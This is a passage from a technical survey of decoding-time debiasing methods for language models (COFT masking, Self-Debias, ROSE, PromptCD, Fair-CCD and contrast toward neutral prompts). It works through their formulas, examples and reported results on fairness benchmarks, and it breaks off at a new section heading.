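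Deletion can also remove information that has nothing to do with the attribute. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, had 18 models compare résumés for jobs in Singapore with and without a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They left the section out of the neutral version because almost any hobby or language suggests some group. When the models chose between the two versions, the longer résumé's win rate was on average about 10 percentage points away from 50%. The groups with the highest and lowest win rates were only 6.5 points apart. The models therefore reacted more to the presence of the section than to the group it suggested, so a correction based on the shorter résumé would mostly adjust for the section's presence.

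Swapping leaves nothing out of the prompt, but Fayyazi and colleagues reject it because it introduces a new attribute instead of removing the old one. Swapping also takes more than a list of word pairs. *Fairness Pruning* (2026), which uses swapped pairs to locate bias inside a model, describes Spanish prompts in which the whole noun phrase has to change, from "el médico" to "la médica", to keep the grammar right. Swapped prompts are more useful as a set, for techniques that average over several groups.

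A model that rewrites the text can handle phrases that no word list covers, but it may change the meaning. In an example from *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), a question about people "embracing and accepting" their homosexuality becomes a fluent but different question about their love. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect rewrites of this kind intractable and treats a model's attempts as approximations.

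*RATE* (2024) detects unwanted changes by having a model rewrite a text to change one attribute and then rewrite the result to change it back. If the rewrites had altered nothing else, the model under study would give the final texts the same scores as the originals. The scores differed, so the rewriting must have changed other things, such as grammar or tone.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested rewriting on its own by giving LLaMA-2-7B a neutral rewrite of each text instead of the original. On Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies, this reduced their measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.28 and accuracy from 84.1% to 82.5%. Their own technique, COFT, reduced bias to 0.11 and accuracy to 83.2%. They tuned COFT's settings but used one fixed instruction for the rewriting. The test also doesn't show how well a rewrite would work as the second prompt in a comparison.

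### How COFT masks a prompt

COFT, which Fayyazi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds its neutral prompt as follows:

1. Collect the sensitive spans, which are words or phrases such as "he", "Latino" or "Middle Eastern". They come from a user's list and from a named-entity detector, a program that finds names of people, places, nationalities and religions. The program combines the two sources and merges overlapping spans. If they disagree, the user's list takes precedence.
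2. Count the tokens in each span.
3. Replace each span with the same number of placeholder tokens. If "Middle Eastern" takes up two tokens, it becomes "[MASK] [MASK]".
4. Leave all other words where they are. This normally includes occupations, because they are often what the model is supposed to predict.
5. Keep this masked prompt for the whole answer, and don't mask the tokens that the model adds.

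The token count matters because a model's predictions depend on each token's position. If the neutral prompt were shorter, words after the edit would have different positions in the two runs, and this shift could cause part of the difference in logits. Fayyazi and colleagues matched the lengths in all versions of their placeholder test, so it doesn't show how much matching them helps.

The rule works well on one of their examples, "Police stopped a Latino driver for a broken taillight. Who likely received a ticket?" The probability that the answer begins with "the Latino driver" is 0.38 for the original prompt and 0.05 for the masked one. With γ set to 0.6, that probability falls to 0.12, and "the driver" becomes the most likely beginning, at 0.29. Omitting the driver's ethnicity doesn't make the answer worse, because the ethnicity is irrelevant to the question.

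Some prompts reveal more than one attribute. On BBQ questions that combine gender and race, masking one attribute at a time gave a bias score of 0.24 and an accuracy of 74.5%, while masking both together gave 0.11 and 73.2%. Running the model on a separate masked prompt for each attribute gave a bias score of 0.13 and raised the overhead from 22% to 38%, so masking all the attributes at once looks like the better default.

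### Choosing a placeholder

Fayyazi and colleagues compared three placeholders, averaging over their fairness benchmarks:

| Placeholder | Toxicity, as a share of the original rate | Change in task accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| "[MASK]" | 44% | −0.3 |
| "a person" | 47% | −0.2 |
| "someone" | 46% | −0.4 |

The choice of placeholder hardly mattered in this test. But each placeholder was repeated to fill the span it replaced, so a four-token name could become "a person a person", and the result is weak evidence about ordinary English with "a person" in it. The figures also come from the complete technique, including its filter on which tokens the model may choose. And a placeholder could leave the toxicity rate unchanged but still make the model treat everyone as a man.

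In one test setting, the program randomly dropped 20% of the detected spans to imitate a detector that misses some. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that COFT tolerates moderate errors of this kind. However, they give no separate figures for this setting, so readers cannot tell how much bias remained because of the missed spans. A real detector's errors are also unlikely to be random. For example, it may miss every instance of an unusual name.

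A placeholder can stop the model from answering. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) replaced the names on Japanese CVs with "[PRIVATE_PERSON]", and GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests. If the neutral prompt caused a refusal during decoding, the comparison would raise the probability of words such as "sorry" in the corrected answer. The other four models scored the masked CVs. Before masking, they had scored CVs with female names about 0.14 points higher than those with male names on a ten-point scale. Masking removed nearly all of that gap, which was inevitable because the CVs in each pair differed only in the name.

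### When the attribute carries meaning

Fayyazi and colleagues give two examples of information that masking can remove. "The Jewish holiday begins at sundown" becomes "The [MASK] holiday begins at sundown", and the model can no longer tell which holiday it is. In "Maria parked. She bought coffee", masking the name leaves "She" without a clear antecedent. "She" also still reveals Maria's gender. Masking the pronoun too would fix that, but then the text would no longer show that the same person parked and bought the coffee.

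Another example is "The nurse finished rounds and then he prepared the reports", where the masked version replaces "he". If the text continues with "and", the probabilities for the next word are 0.22 for "he" and 0.18 for "they" in the original run, and 0.09 and 0.25 in the masked run. The correction makes "they" more likely than "he", and the sentence ends "and they filed their notes" instead of "and he filed his notes". Fayyazi and colleagues present this as the technique working as intended. But the user has already said that this nurse is a man, so "he" isn't a stereotype, and "they" could suggest that several people filed the notes, which would be an error in a medical or legal record.

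There are two suggested remedies for meaning lost to masking. The first is a list of exempt terms, which would keep "Jewish" in a sentence about a Jewish holiday. The word then keeps all its influence, including any the user wanted to remove. One sentence about a holiday also doesn't justify exempting "Jewish" everywhere, so the decision has to depend on context. The second is a softer mask with a hint, such as "[MASK] (a holiday)". The hint indicates what kind of thing is missing, but not which holiday it is, and the extra words mean the two prompts no longer have the same number of tokens unless the program makes up the difference elsewhere.

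Giving each person a consistent label is a better solution to lost antecedents. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) describe bc2, their program for redacting police reports, which replaces Jane Doe with "[Victim 3]" wherever she appears. A neutral prompt could use "[Person 1]" for both Maria's name and her pronouns.

### Whom the model imagines instead

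Removing a person's gender from a prompt doesn't stop a model from defaulting to one. The clearest evidence comes from image generators. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises work by Ghosh and Caliskan, who found that Stable Diffusion's images for "a person" most resembled its images of light-skinned men from Western countries.

Language models differ more. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) examines about 23,800 stories that six models wrote about animal characters. In 57.2% of them, the model avoided giving the main character a gender or used a neutral pronoun such as "it". But GPT-5.1 made the character male in 65.2% of its stories, compared with 39.8% for people completing similar stories. OLMo, an open model, made 11.5% of its characters male and 3.2% female. Stories about animals may not show how models treat people. In a small test in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), ChatGPT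 wrote about "a person" and gave some characters names such as Mark or Sarah and others neutral names such as Alex.

If the model treats "the candidate" as a man by default, the correction mainly changes its answers about women, as in the corpus where most people were men. Users therefore have to measure this default on their own model, for instance by sampling a few hundred continuations of the neutral prompt and counting the pronouns.

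### Clues that survive redaction

Deleting a name or pronoun also leaves proxies for a person's group, such as languages and hobbies, in the text. Tan and colleagues' résumés contained no names, yet models identified the candidates' ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 and their gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. F1 combines missed and false identifications on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the languages alone. Its score for gender was 0.47 with only the languages, then rose to 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical clues, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so ordinary résumés should reveal less.

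Real documents still reveal a good deal. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. Walia and colleagues measured how well a statistical model could still tell whether the arrested person was white. Their measure is the chance that the model correctly ranks a report about a non-white person above one about a white person from the same county, so 0.5 is guessing:

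| Clues available | Score |
|---|---|
| All clues in the report | 0.82 |
| Those left after the legally required redaction | 0.70 |
| Those left after also removing locations, hairstyles and eye colour | 0.63 |
| Only basic facts, such as the county and the alleged offence | 0.53 |

These scores hold only if the redaction is perfect. Microsoft Presidio, an open-source tool, missed at least one name in 71.3% of reports, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter did so in 66.6%. Privacy Filter had found every name on Hoffstedde and colleagues' standardised CVs, so a detector's success on tidy documents is weak evidence of how it will perform on long, messy ones. Walia and colleagues' bc2, which uses a language model, missed a name in only 2.1%. It has to recognise whether "Will" is a name or a verb and whether "black" describes a person or a car. An early version overlooked police abbreviations such as "W/F"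 for a white woman.

Even word choice can be a clue to a person's gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender was still easy to recover from German résumés written by language models after the résumés were anonymised and reworded to be gender-neutral, but ethnicity was hard to recover. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), classifiers predicted an applicant's gender with 63% accuracy even though every letter used female names and pronouns. Masking the most telling words lowered accuracy only to 60%.

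Fayyazi and colleagues address this by having a dictionary or a fast language model also mark family roles and phrases that suggest a social class. But proxies often carry information the task needs. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) suggests that one could rewrite inputs in "standard" dialect to hide a speaker's group. Walia and colleagues would leave a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English as they are, because prosecutors need an unmodified account of the facts. Their rule is safer wherever someone's exact words may matter, although the neutral prompt will then still reveal something about race.

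### Checklist for a neutral prompt

1. Put the two prompts side by side. Every change should serve the written statement of which influence to remove.
2. Give the neutral prompt to someone who hasn't seen the original. They should be able to do the task and tell the people in the text apart.
3. Run the model on the neutral prompt alone, and look for refusals or remarks about the placeholder.
4. Have the model continue the neutral prompt many times, and count the genders or groups it assumes.
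5. Neutralise a batch of prompts for which the attribute is known, and have a capable model guess it. If it guesses well, find out which clues it used and decide whether the task needs them.
6. Try a second neutral wording. If the corrected output changes much, report the results for both.

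## Moving away from a bias-eliciting prompt

With a bias-eliciting prompt, nobody has to find and remove the clues to an attribute, because the user's text stays as it is. The program adds a sentence that encourages the bias and penalises the words that this sentence makes more likely. Schick and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 under the name Self-Debias. (*Self-Debias* (2026) describes a different method, which trains a model to correct itself.)

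### How Self-Debias works

The program needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour, such as "a threat" or "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". It then proceeds as follows:

1. Put the description into a template, for example "The following text contains a threat:", and place the result in front of the original prompt.
2. Run the model with and without this addition.
3. For every possible next word, compute

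   Δ = original probability − elicited probability

4. If Δ is zero or positive, leave the word's probability alone. If Δ is negative, multiply the original probability by exp(κΔ).
5. Divide all the probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and choose the next word.

The decay constant κ sets how severe the penalty is. Schick and colleagues considered setting the probability of every suspect word to zero. But perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, becomes infinite if the model gives the correct next word a probability of zero even once. For the same reason, they never let the multiplier fall below 0.01 in their experiments.

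Here are the multipliers for a common word and a rare one:

| | Original probability | Elicited probability | Δ | κ = 10 | κ = 50 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Rare word | 0.001 | 0.003 | −0.002 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The eliciting sentence triples the probability of the rare word and raises that of the common word by only 60%, yet the common word gets a far larger penalty because Δ is a difference between probabilities, which is always small for rare words. One rare word hardly matters, since the model seldom chooses it. But if a hundred different insults each have a probability of 0.001, the model will choose one of them 10% of the time, and the correction at κ = 50 only lowers this to about 9%. A formula that uses logarithms of probabilities, like those later in this section, penalises the rare word more.

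The penalty is also weak when the prompt makes the unwanted text almost certain. If a word already has a probability of 0.95, the eliciting sentence can raise it by at most 0.05, so the multiplier at κ = 10 can't fall below 0.61. It remains by far the most likely next word. In one example from Schick and colleagues, the prompt ended partway through an abusive quotation from a police report. At κ = 10, the model completed it with the same death threats as it did without the penalty.

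To reduce several kinds of behaviour at once, the program computes Δ for each description and uses the lowest value, so a word gets a penalty if any description makes it more likely. With six descriptions, the model runs seven times for every token, once for each description and once for the original prompt.

The method depends on the model recognising the behaviour from its description. Schick and colleagues tested this by showing models a text and asking whether it contained, for example, a threat. The smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance. The largest, GPT2-XL, matched the labels from Perspective API, an automated classifier, 72.7% of the time on average, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model matched them 87.3% of the time. This suggests that elicitation should work better with larger models, at least for behaviour that is easy to describe.

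### Results on GPT-2 and BERT

The main test used GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that continues a given text. Schick and colleagues gave it 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations and had it write 20 tokens for each. Perspective API scored the results for six attributes, including threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. Self-Debias targeted all six at once.

| Method | Average rate of unwanted attributes | Perplexity |
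|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-Debias, κ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-Debias, κ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-Debias, κ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Self-Debias with keywords, κ = 100 | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| Filter with 403 banned words | 27.2% | – |
| Word filter and Self-Debias, κ = 10 | 22.2% | – |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 32.8% | 18.8 |
| Further training and Self-Debias, κ = 10 | 25.0% | 18.9 |

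At κ = 10, Self-Debias was about as effective as the word filter, and perplexity hardly changed. At κ = 100, it reduced the rate by more than half, but perplexity rose to 21.4. Keywords such as "sexist" and "violent" worked less well than full descriptions. Combining Self-Debias with the filter or the extra training worked better than using either method alone, so Self-Debias was preventing some text that the filter and the extra training missed.

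Schick and colleagues took their descriptions from Perspective API's definitions and then used the API to judge the output, so they also had three crowdworkers rate each continuation for 100 of the prompts, at κ = 100. The workers found the unwanted attributes much less often than the classifier did, but the rate they found fell by a similar proportion, from 25.2% to 12.7%. They judged 87.0% of the corrected continuations fluent, compared with 83.3% of the originals, and 91.0% coherent, compared with 86.3%. The correction therefore raised perplexity without making the writing worse, at least in continuations of 20 tokens.

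These results concern toxic language. For stereotypes, Schick and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is 50%. They tested three models that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, with κ at 50 and the template "The following text discriminates against people because of their" followed by the category:

| Model | All categories | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.5% → 56.8% | 67.9% → 77.4% |
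| BERT-large | 59.7% → 56.4% | 65.5% → 69.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 65.5% → 58.8% | 64.3% → 67.9% |

The overall scores improved, but the score for sexual orientation got worse in all three models. Schick and colleagues suspect that the template doesn't suit these items. One pair is "You can't trust gay guys at all" and the same sentence about straight guys. Both sentences discriminate against people because of their sexual orientation, so the template fits both and doesn't distinguish the more stereotyped one. Some categories in CrowS-Pairs also have only a few dozen items, which makes their scores unreliable.

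The mismatch points to a general difficulty with elicitation, which is that the extra sentence makes many harmless words more likely as well as biased ones. A sentence about gender discrimination, for example, will probably make "women" more likely because it introduces gender as a topic. The correction would then make the model less likely to mention women at all. Schick and colleagues report that their method often penalises harmless words. It also evaluates each word using only the text before it, so it can reject a word that the rest of the sentence would have made acceptable.

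An advantage of this method is that users can choose what to suppress. A crime novelist can suppress racism but allow violence by leaving the description of violence out of the bias-eliciting prompt, without retraining the model or drawing up a list of banned words.

### Why not just ask for unbiased text?

Asking a model for unbiased text takes one sentence and one run of the model. In 2021, Schick and colleagues instead prompted for biased text and steered the model away from it, partly because language models often misunderstood negation, so a prompt like "The following text does not contain a threat" might fail. Separate eliciting prompts also made it easy to handle several attributes together.

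Self-Debias avoids asking the model for unbiased text mainly because the request would change too much. When someone announces that a text is not racist, readers expect something that could be mistaken for racism, and a remark about the weather would surprise them. A model trained on human writing will reproduce similar patterns, so the announcement affects the probability of every word. Self-Debias penalises only the words that the eliciting sentence makes more likely and leaves the relative odds of all other words unchanged.

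Unlike GPT2-XL, current assistants are trained to follow instructions, so one can tell them to avoid stereotypes. This makes the argument about negation weaker, but it still partly applies. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary version of a question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, so negation may work less well against strong stereotypes.

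"Don't use stereotypes" is a much more natural request than asking what is not the capital of Spain. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) tested such a request on recent models in *StereoTales*. They had the models write stories about a character with one given attribute and looked for other attributes that came up unusually often, such as a job in finance for Jewish characters. Forbidding stereotypes reduced the number of these associations, while asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. The drop in harmful associations alone was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) argues that prohibitions can backfire even when the model understands them.

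There is better evidence for the argument that asking changes too much. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 65 scenarios that call for a yes or no about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's gender and race, and compared the model's log-odds of "yes" with its log-odds for the same scenario without either detail. The table gives the average distance between the two:

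| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

All three instructions moved the models' answers further from those they gave when the information was actually missing. The instructions narrowed most of the gaps between groups, but they also shifted answers for everyone. Qwen, for example, became more likely to answer "yes" whatever the person's group. Sometimes the bias reversed. On a scholarship application, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men of every race, but it favoured women when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender.

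The second reason, about handling several attributes, is now weak because one instruction can name any number of them. The remaining reason is that an instruction's effect is hard to predict. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), no prompting strategy worked consistently across models, and one led Llama 3 70B to rewrite the test sentences instead of answering the questions.

This doesn't show that subtraction works better. Christian and Mazor didn't test it, and the effects of a bias-eliciting prompt are as hard to predict as those of any other instruction. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Changing the prompt tended to make output safer but could worsen bias. Methods that act during or after decoding brought modest gains in safety and truthfulness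 with little loss of usefulness, but Si and colleagues don't list bias among these gains. Of the 27 papers they surveyed, 22 were about unsafe output or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and few dealt with bias. The practical choice is to test a plain instruction first, and to try subtraction if the instruction fails or changes answers that should have stayed the same.

### Subtraction in instruction-tuned models

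Instruction-tuned models can be prompted to behave badly with a direct order. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) runs the model once with a system prompt that asks for safe answers and once with a "reverse" prompt that asks for harmful ones, then subtracts a multiple of the second set of logits from the first. Unlike Self-Debias, this subtraction affects every token, including those that the reverse prompt makes less likely.

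ROSE raised the average score of each of the ten models tested on a multiple-choice safety test, but results in the unfairness and bias category were less consistent. On the English questions in that category, seven models improved and three got worse, with changes ranging from a gain of 5.1 percentage points for Chinese-Alpaca-7B to a loss of 4.2 for Vicuna-13B. A reverse prompt that asks for harm in general may not bring out much social bias, so subtracting its predictions may not remove much.

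Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, extended the idea to any behaviour that one can describe in a pair of opposite prompts. For each token, the program computes

score = log(probability under the positive prompt) − w × log(probability under the negative prompt)

and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. The weight w is 0.5 in the experiments on text. (The paper writes γ for it, but it isn't the contrast strength γ, which moves logits toward a neutral prompt.)

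The argument for subtraction is that a good prompt often moves the model in the right direction but not far enough. In one test, the prompt falsely stated that the official language of France is English, and the model was supposed to answer from the prompt. For LLaMA2-7B-Chat, this raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1, but "French" still had 17.6, so greedy decoding would have produced "French". A negative prompt, which tells the model to rely on its memory, should favour "French" even more, so subtracting the prediction made under that prompt can put "English" ahead. Similarly, an instruction could raise the logit of a fair answer but still leave it below that of a stereotyped one.

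The formula changes the token probabilities even when both prompts produce the same ones. If both prompts give one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, a w of 0.5 reduces the odds between them from 4 to 2. The order of the tokens stays the same, so greedy decoding is unaffected, but random sampling will choose the less likely token more often. Multiplying the first logarithm by 1 + w would avoid this.

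The other side effect is that the program can choose nonsensical tokens that are improbable under both prompts. For example, with w at 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.0001 under the positive prompt and one in a trillion under the negative prompt scores higher than a token with a probability of 0.5 under both. Bi and colleagues prevent this with a filter that admits only tokens that are plausible under the positive prompt. They measured how often answers to factual questions contained either the answer in the prompt or the one from the model's memory. For LLaMA3-8B, this rate was 85.5% with the filter and 53.8% without it. Without the filter, the rate for the other three models fell by a similar or larger proportion.

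Bi and colleagues tested harmful requests using a benchmark of 1,350 adversarial prompts in nine categories, including bias. The share of safe responses rose from 12.2% to 95.3% for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, from 17.6% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 9.9% to 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but they don't report separate results for bias. They also didn't test the positive prompt alone on these requests, so part of the improvement may come from asking for safe answers rather than from the subtraction. Generating each token took 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as usual.

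Before using a negative prompt, it helps to read what the model writes when given only that prompt, because an assistant trained to refuse may respond to a request for sexist text with "I can't help with that". The subtraction would then lower the probability of refusing in the corrected answer, which is the opposite of what the user wants.

### Fair-CCD: contrasting two groups

Subtraction can also correct decisions about people. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fair-CCD*, presented a technique for this at the language-processing conference ACL. The model reads a person's record, such as age, education, occupation and sex, and chooses between two labels. Before the record, the program inserts one of three sentences, which a language model writes in advance. For predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, they are:

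- **Minority template:** "Women are frequently recognized in high-earning professions."
- **Majority template:** "High-income positions are frequently seen as aligned with male performance."
- **Neutral template:** "Men and women are both represented across income levels."

The majority template has the role of the bias-eliciting prompt. The neutral template is not a neutral prompt in the sense of the earlier sections, because the person's sex remains in the record. The program runs the model with each template and once without any, and then computes

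corrected logit = neutral + α × (minority − majority) + β × (neutral − untreated)

where each name stands for the label's logit in that run. Xia's correction toward a neutral prompt, by comparison, needs only two runs.

The weights α and β come from the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current prediction. A model has many layers, each with its own attention weights. In every layer, the program looks at the attention that goes to the words of the record and computes the share s that falls on sensitive words, such as "Female". The remaining share is n = 1 − s. The layer's contributions to the two weights are

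α for the layer = ½ × [|s(minority) − s(neutral)| + |s(majority) − s(neutral)|] / s(neutral)

β for the layer = |n(untreated) − n(neutral)| / n(untreated)

The program adds up each kind of contribution over all layers and scales the two totals so that α + β = 1. For example, suppose s is 0.10 with the neutral template, 0.14 with the minority template, 0.12 with the majority template and 0.08 without a template. The layer's contribution to α is then ½ × (0.04 + 0.02) / 0.10 = 0.30, and its contribution to β is 0.02 / 0.92 = 0.02. If this were the only layer, α would be 0.93 and β would be 0.07.

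Attention sets the size of the correction for each person but can't change the correction's direction. The absolute values make both weights positive, so the program always adds the minority template's effect and subtracts the majority template's. Because the weights add up to 1, they can't both be small, so a record on which the model shows no bias still gets a correction whenever the templates affect the logits. A change in attention is also only indirect evidence of bias, since a model can attend to a word without that word affecting its output.

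### A sign that contradicts its explanation

Liu and colleagues call the last term of their formula a regularization that penalises large departures from the model's untreated prediction. As written, the term does the reverse. Without the middle term, the formula gives

neutral + β × (neutral − untreated) = untreated + (1 + β) × (neutral − untreated)

This formula moves the prediction from the untreated logit past the neutral template's logit, since the contrast strength γ would be 1 + β. To keep the prediction from overshooting the neutral logit, the last term would have to be β × (untreated − neutral).

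The sign can decide a case. Suppose the log-odds of a high income for one woman are −1.0 without a template, −0.6 with the neutral template, −0.2 with the minority template and −0.9 with the majority template. Let α be 0.7 and β 0.3. The published formula gives

−0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.01

so the model just barely predicts a high income. With the opposite sign in the last term, the result is −0.23 and the prediction stays low.

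When Liu and colleagues removed the term, accuracy fell and fairness hardly changed. They take this to confirm that the term stabilises the predictions. The result suggests that the term is useful, but not that it keeps predictions close to the untreated ones. The neutral template may instead improve the answers and the term may amplify that improvement, although the template alone brought only limited gains. Anyone reproducing the method should try the term with both a positive and a negative sign.

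### Results on COMPAS and Adult

Liu and colleagues tested five open models on two datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend, with race as the protected attribute. Adult contains census records, with income as the outcome and gender as the attribute. The gap in the table is the difference between two groups in the share of favourable predictions, so 0 means equal shares:

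| Model | COMPAS gap | COMPAS accuracy | Adult gap | Adult accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.369 → 0.253 | 64.9% → 65.2% | 0.126 → 0.018 | 76.0% → 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.331 → 0.053 | 65.3% → 70.9% | 0.164 → 0.091 | 78.8% → 79.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.315 → 0.169 | 66.2% → 70.5% | 0.158 → 0.017 | 72.6% → 75.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.479 → 0.067 | 58.1% → 68.7% | 0.279 → 0.008 | 67.1% → 70.5% |
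| LLaMA3-11B | 0.534 → 0.111 | 61.0% → 62.8% | 0.145 → 0.002 | 62.3% → 66.6% |

The gap shrank and accuracy rose in all ten cases, but the size of the effect varied widely. On COMPAS, the correction removed 86% of the gap for LLaMA3-8B but only 31% for Qwen2.5-7B. Another method, which puts carefully chosen example cases in the prompt, did slightly better for Qwen2.5-7B, with a gap of 0.245. For LLaMA3-8B, that method reduced the gap to 0.038, but accuracy fell to 48.8%, so the small gap was of little use.

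Liu and colleagues also compared only the people for whom the positive label was correct. On COMPAS, the gap between the groups in the share of these people who received that label fell from 0.526 to 0.048 for LLaMA3-8B, and from 0.300 to 0.196 for Qwen2.5-7B. This is reassuring because a program could equalise the overall shares by giving the positive label to the wrong people in one group, which would leave a gap on this second measure. The direction of the gaps is less clear than their size, because the paper's definitions imply that a positive difference should go with a ratio above 1, but the COMPAS results mostly combine positive differences with ratios below 1.

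All these figures describe groups, so they don't show whether a particular defendant would have received the same prediction if the record had given a different race.

### Is it neutral to favour one group?

Fair-CCD requires someone to decide beforehand which group is disadvantaged. The formula then always favours that group's template, even if the model is not biased against the group in that task. In Christian and Mazor's scenarios, both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 favoured Black people by default. Liu and colleagues also corrected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on COMPAS, where the bias was in the opposite direction. If a bank used the COMPAS assumption about race for decisions like those in Christian and Mazor's scenarios, the correction could widen the gap.

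The two opposing templates also differ in more than the group they name. The minority template for COMPAS describes Black people as "capable of rehabilitation and low recidivism risk". The majority template describes white people as "less likely to commit another offense", which is a comparison and doesn't mention rehabilitation. The difference between the two runs therefore reflects wording as well as race. A cleaner pair would use the same sentence and change only the name of the group.

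Even with matched sentences, subtracting one from the other deliberately favours one group. This can be justified, for instance if earlier tests have shown that a model underrates qualified women by about as much as the correction adds. The aim is then to offset a known bias, not to estimate what the model would have predicted without knowing the person's sex. Anyone reporting on such a system should say which group the templates favour and why.

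An evaluation should also give results for cases in which the uncorrected model showed no gap. If a man and a woman with the same record received the same prediction before the correction and different ones after it, the correction has introduced a bias.

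## Moving toward a neutral prompt or an average over groups

Self-Debias and its successors push the output away from a prompt that brings out the bias, and it is hard to predict where the output will end up. Moving toward a neutral prompt is more predictable, because the neutral run supplies a definite end point. The rule from the first section was

corrected logit = original logit − γ × (original logit − neutral logit)

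and a little algebra shows how it behaves at each setting of γ.

### What the rule does to probabilities

Collecting the terms gives

corrected logit = (1 − γ) × original logit + γ × neutral logit

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, which turns this sum into a product. The corrected probability of a token v is therefore

corrected p(v) = original p(v)^(1 − γ) × neutral p(v)^γ / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all tokens. For γ between 0 and 1, the range that Fayyazi and colleagues use in COFT, this is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions. With equal weights, it means multiplying the two probabilities and taking the square root. In the earlier example about Mrs Smith, "independent" had a probability of 0.67 in the original run and 0.40 in the neutral run. The square root of their product is 0.52. The same calculation gives 0.28 for "frail" and 0.16 for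 "unable". Dividing each by their sum gives 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16 (before rounding), the same values as subtracting the logits.

Z is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when one token is set against another:

corrected log-odds = (1 − γ) × original log-odds + γ × neutral log-odds

The log-odds between any two tokens therefore change linearly with γ. At γ = 1, the original term disappears, leaving the neutral prompt's prediction, so skipping the original run halves the computation. When γ is above 1, the original run has a negative weight.

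The formula also shows how much of a gap between two people remains. If a man's prompt and a woman's prompt have the same neutral version, the neutral terms cancel in the comparison:

corrected gap in log-odds = (1 − γ) × original gap in log-odds

Suppose a model recommends a loan with a probability of 0.80 for a man, 0.50 for a woman with the same record and 0.70 for "the applicant":

| γ | Man | Woman |
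|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

At γ = 0.6, 40% of the gap in log-odds remains. At γ = 1.5, the gap reverses and the model favours the woman. A setting above 1 therefore needs a specific justification, such as evidence that proxies in the neutral prompt still carry part of the bias.

Several decoding methods with other aims use the same arithmetic. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's, because faults such as repetition are more common in small models. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) compares one model's predictions with and without a document in the prompt. Its method, context-aware decoding, is the rule above with a negative γ (−0.5 or −1 in the main tests), so it strengthens the document's influence instead of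 removing it. This helps when a model answers from memory although the document contradicts it. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lets a user adjust the setting to amplify or weaken the effect of a personal detail such as "I am a toddler". *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) adds a switch that ignores the context when it is uninformative.

An example from He and colleagues suggests that setting γ too high can make the model's answers wrong. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat to explain Newton's second law, adding the context that the user had got a D- in school science. At a setting equivalent to γ = 3, the model called it "the law of torque" and explained rotation instead of force and acceleration. They also found that weakening a context had a less visible effect than strengthening it. Their explanation is that the opposite of a context may have no clear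 meaning.

### The traffic stop

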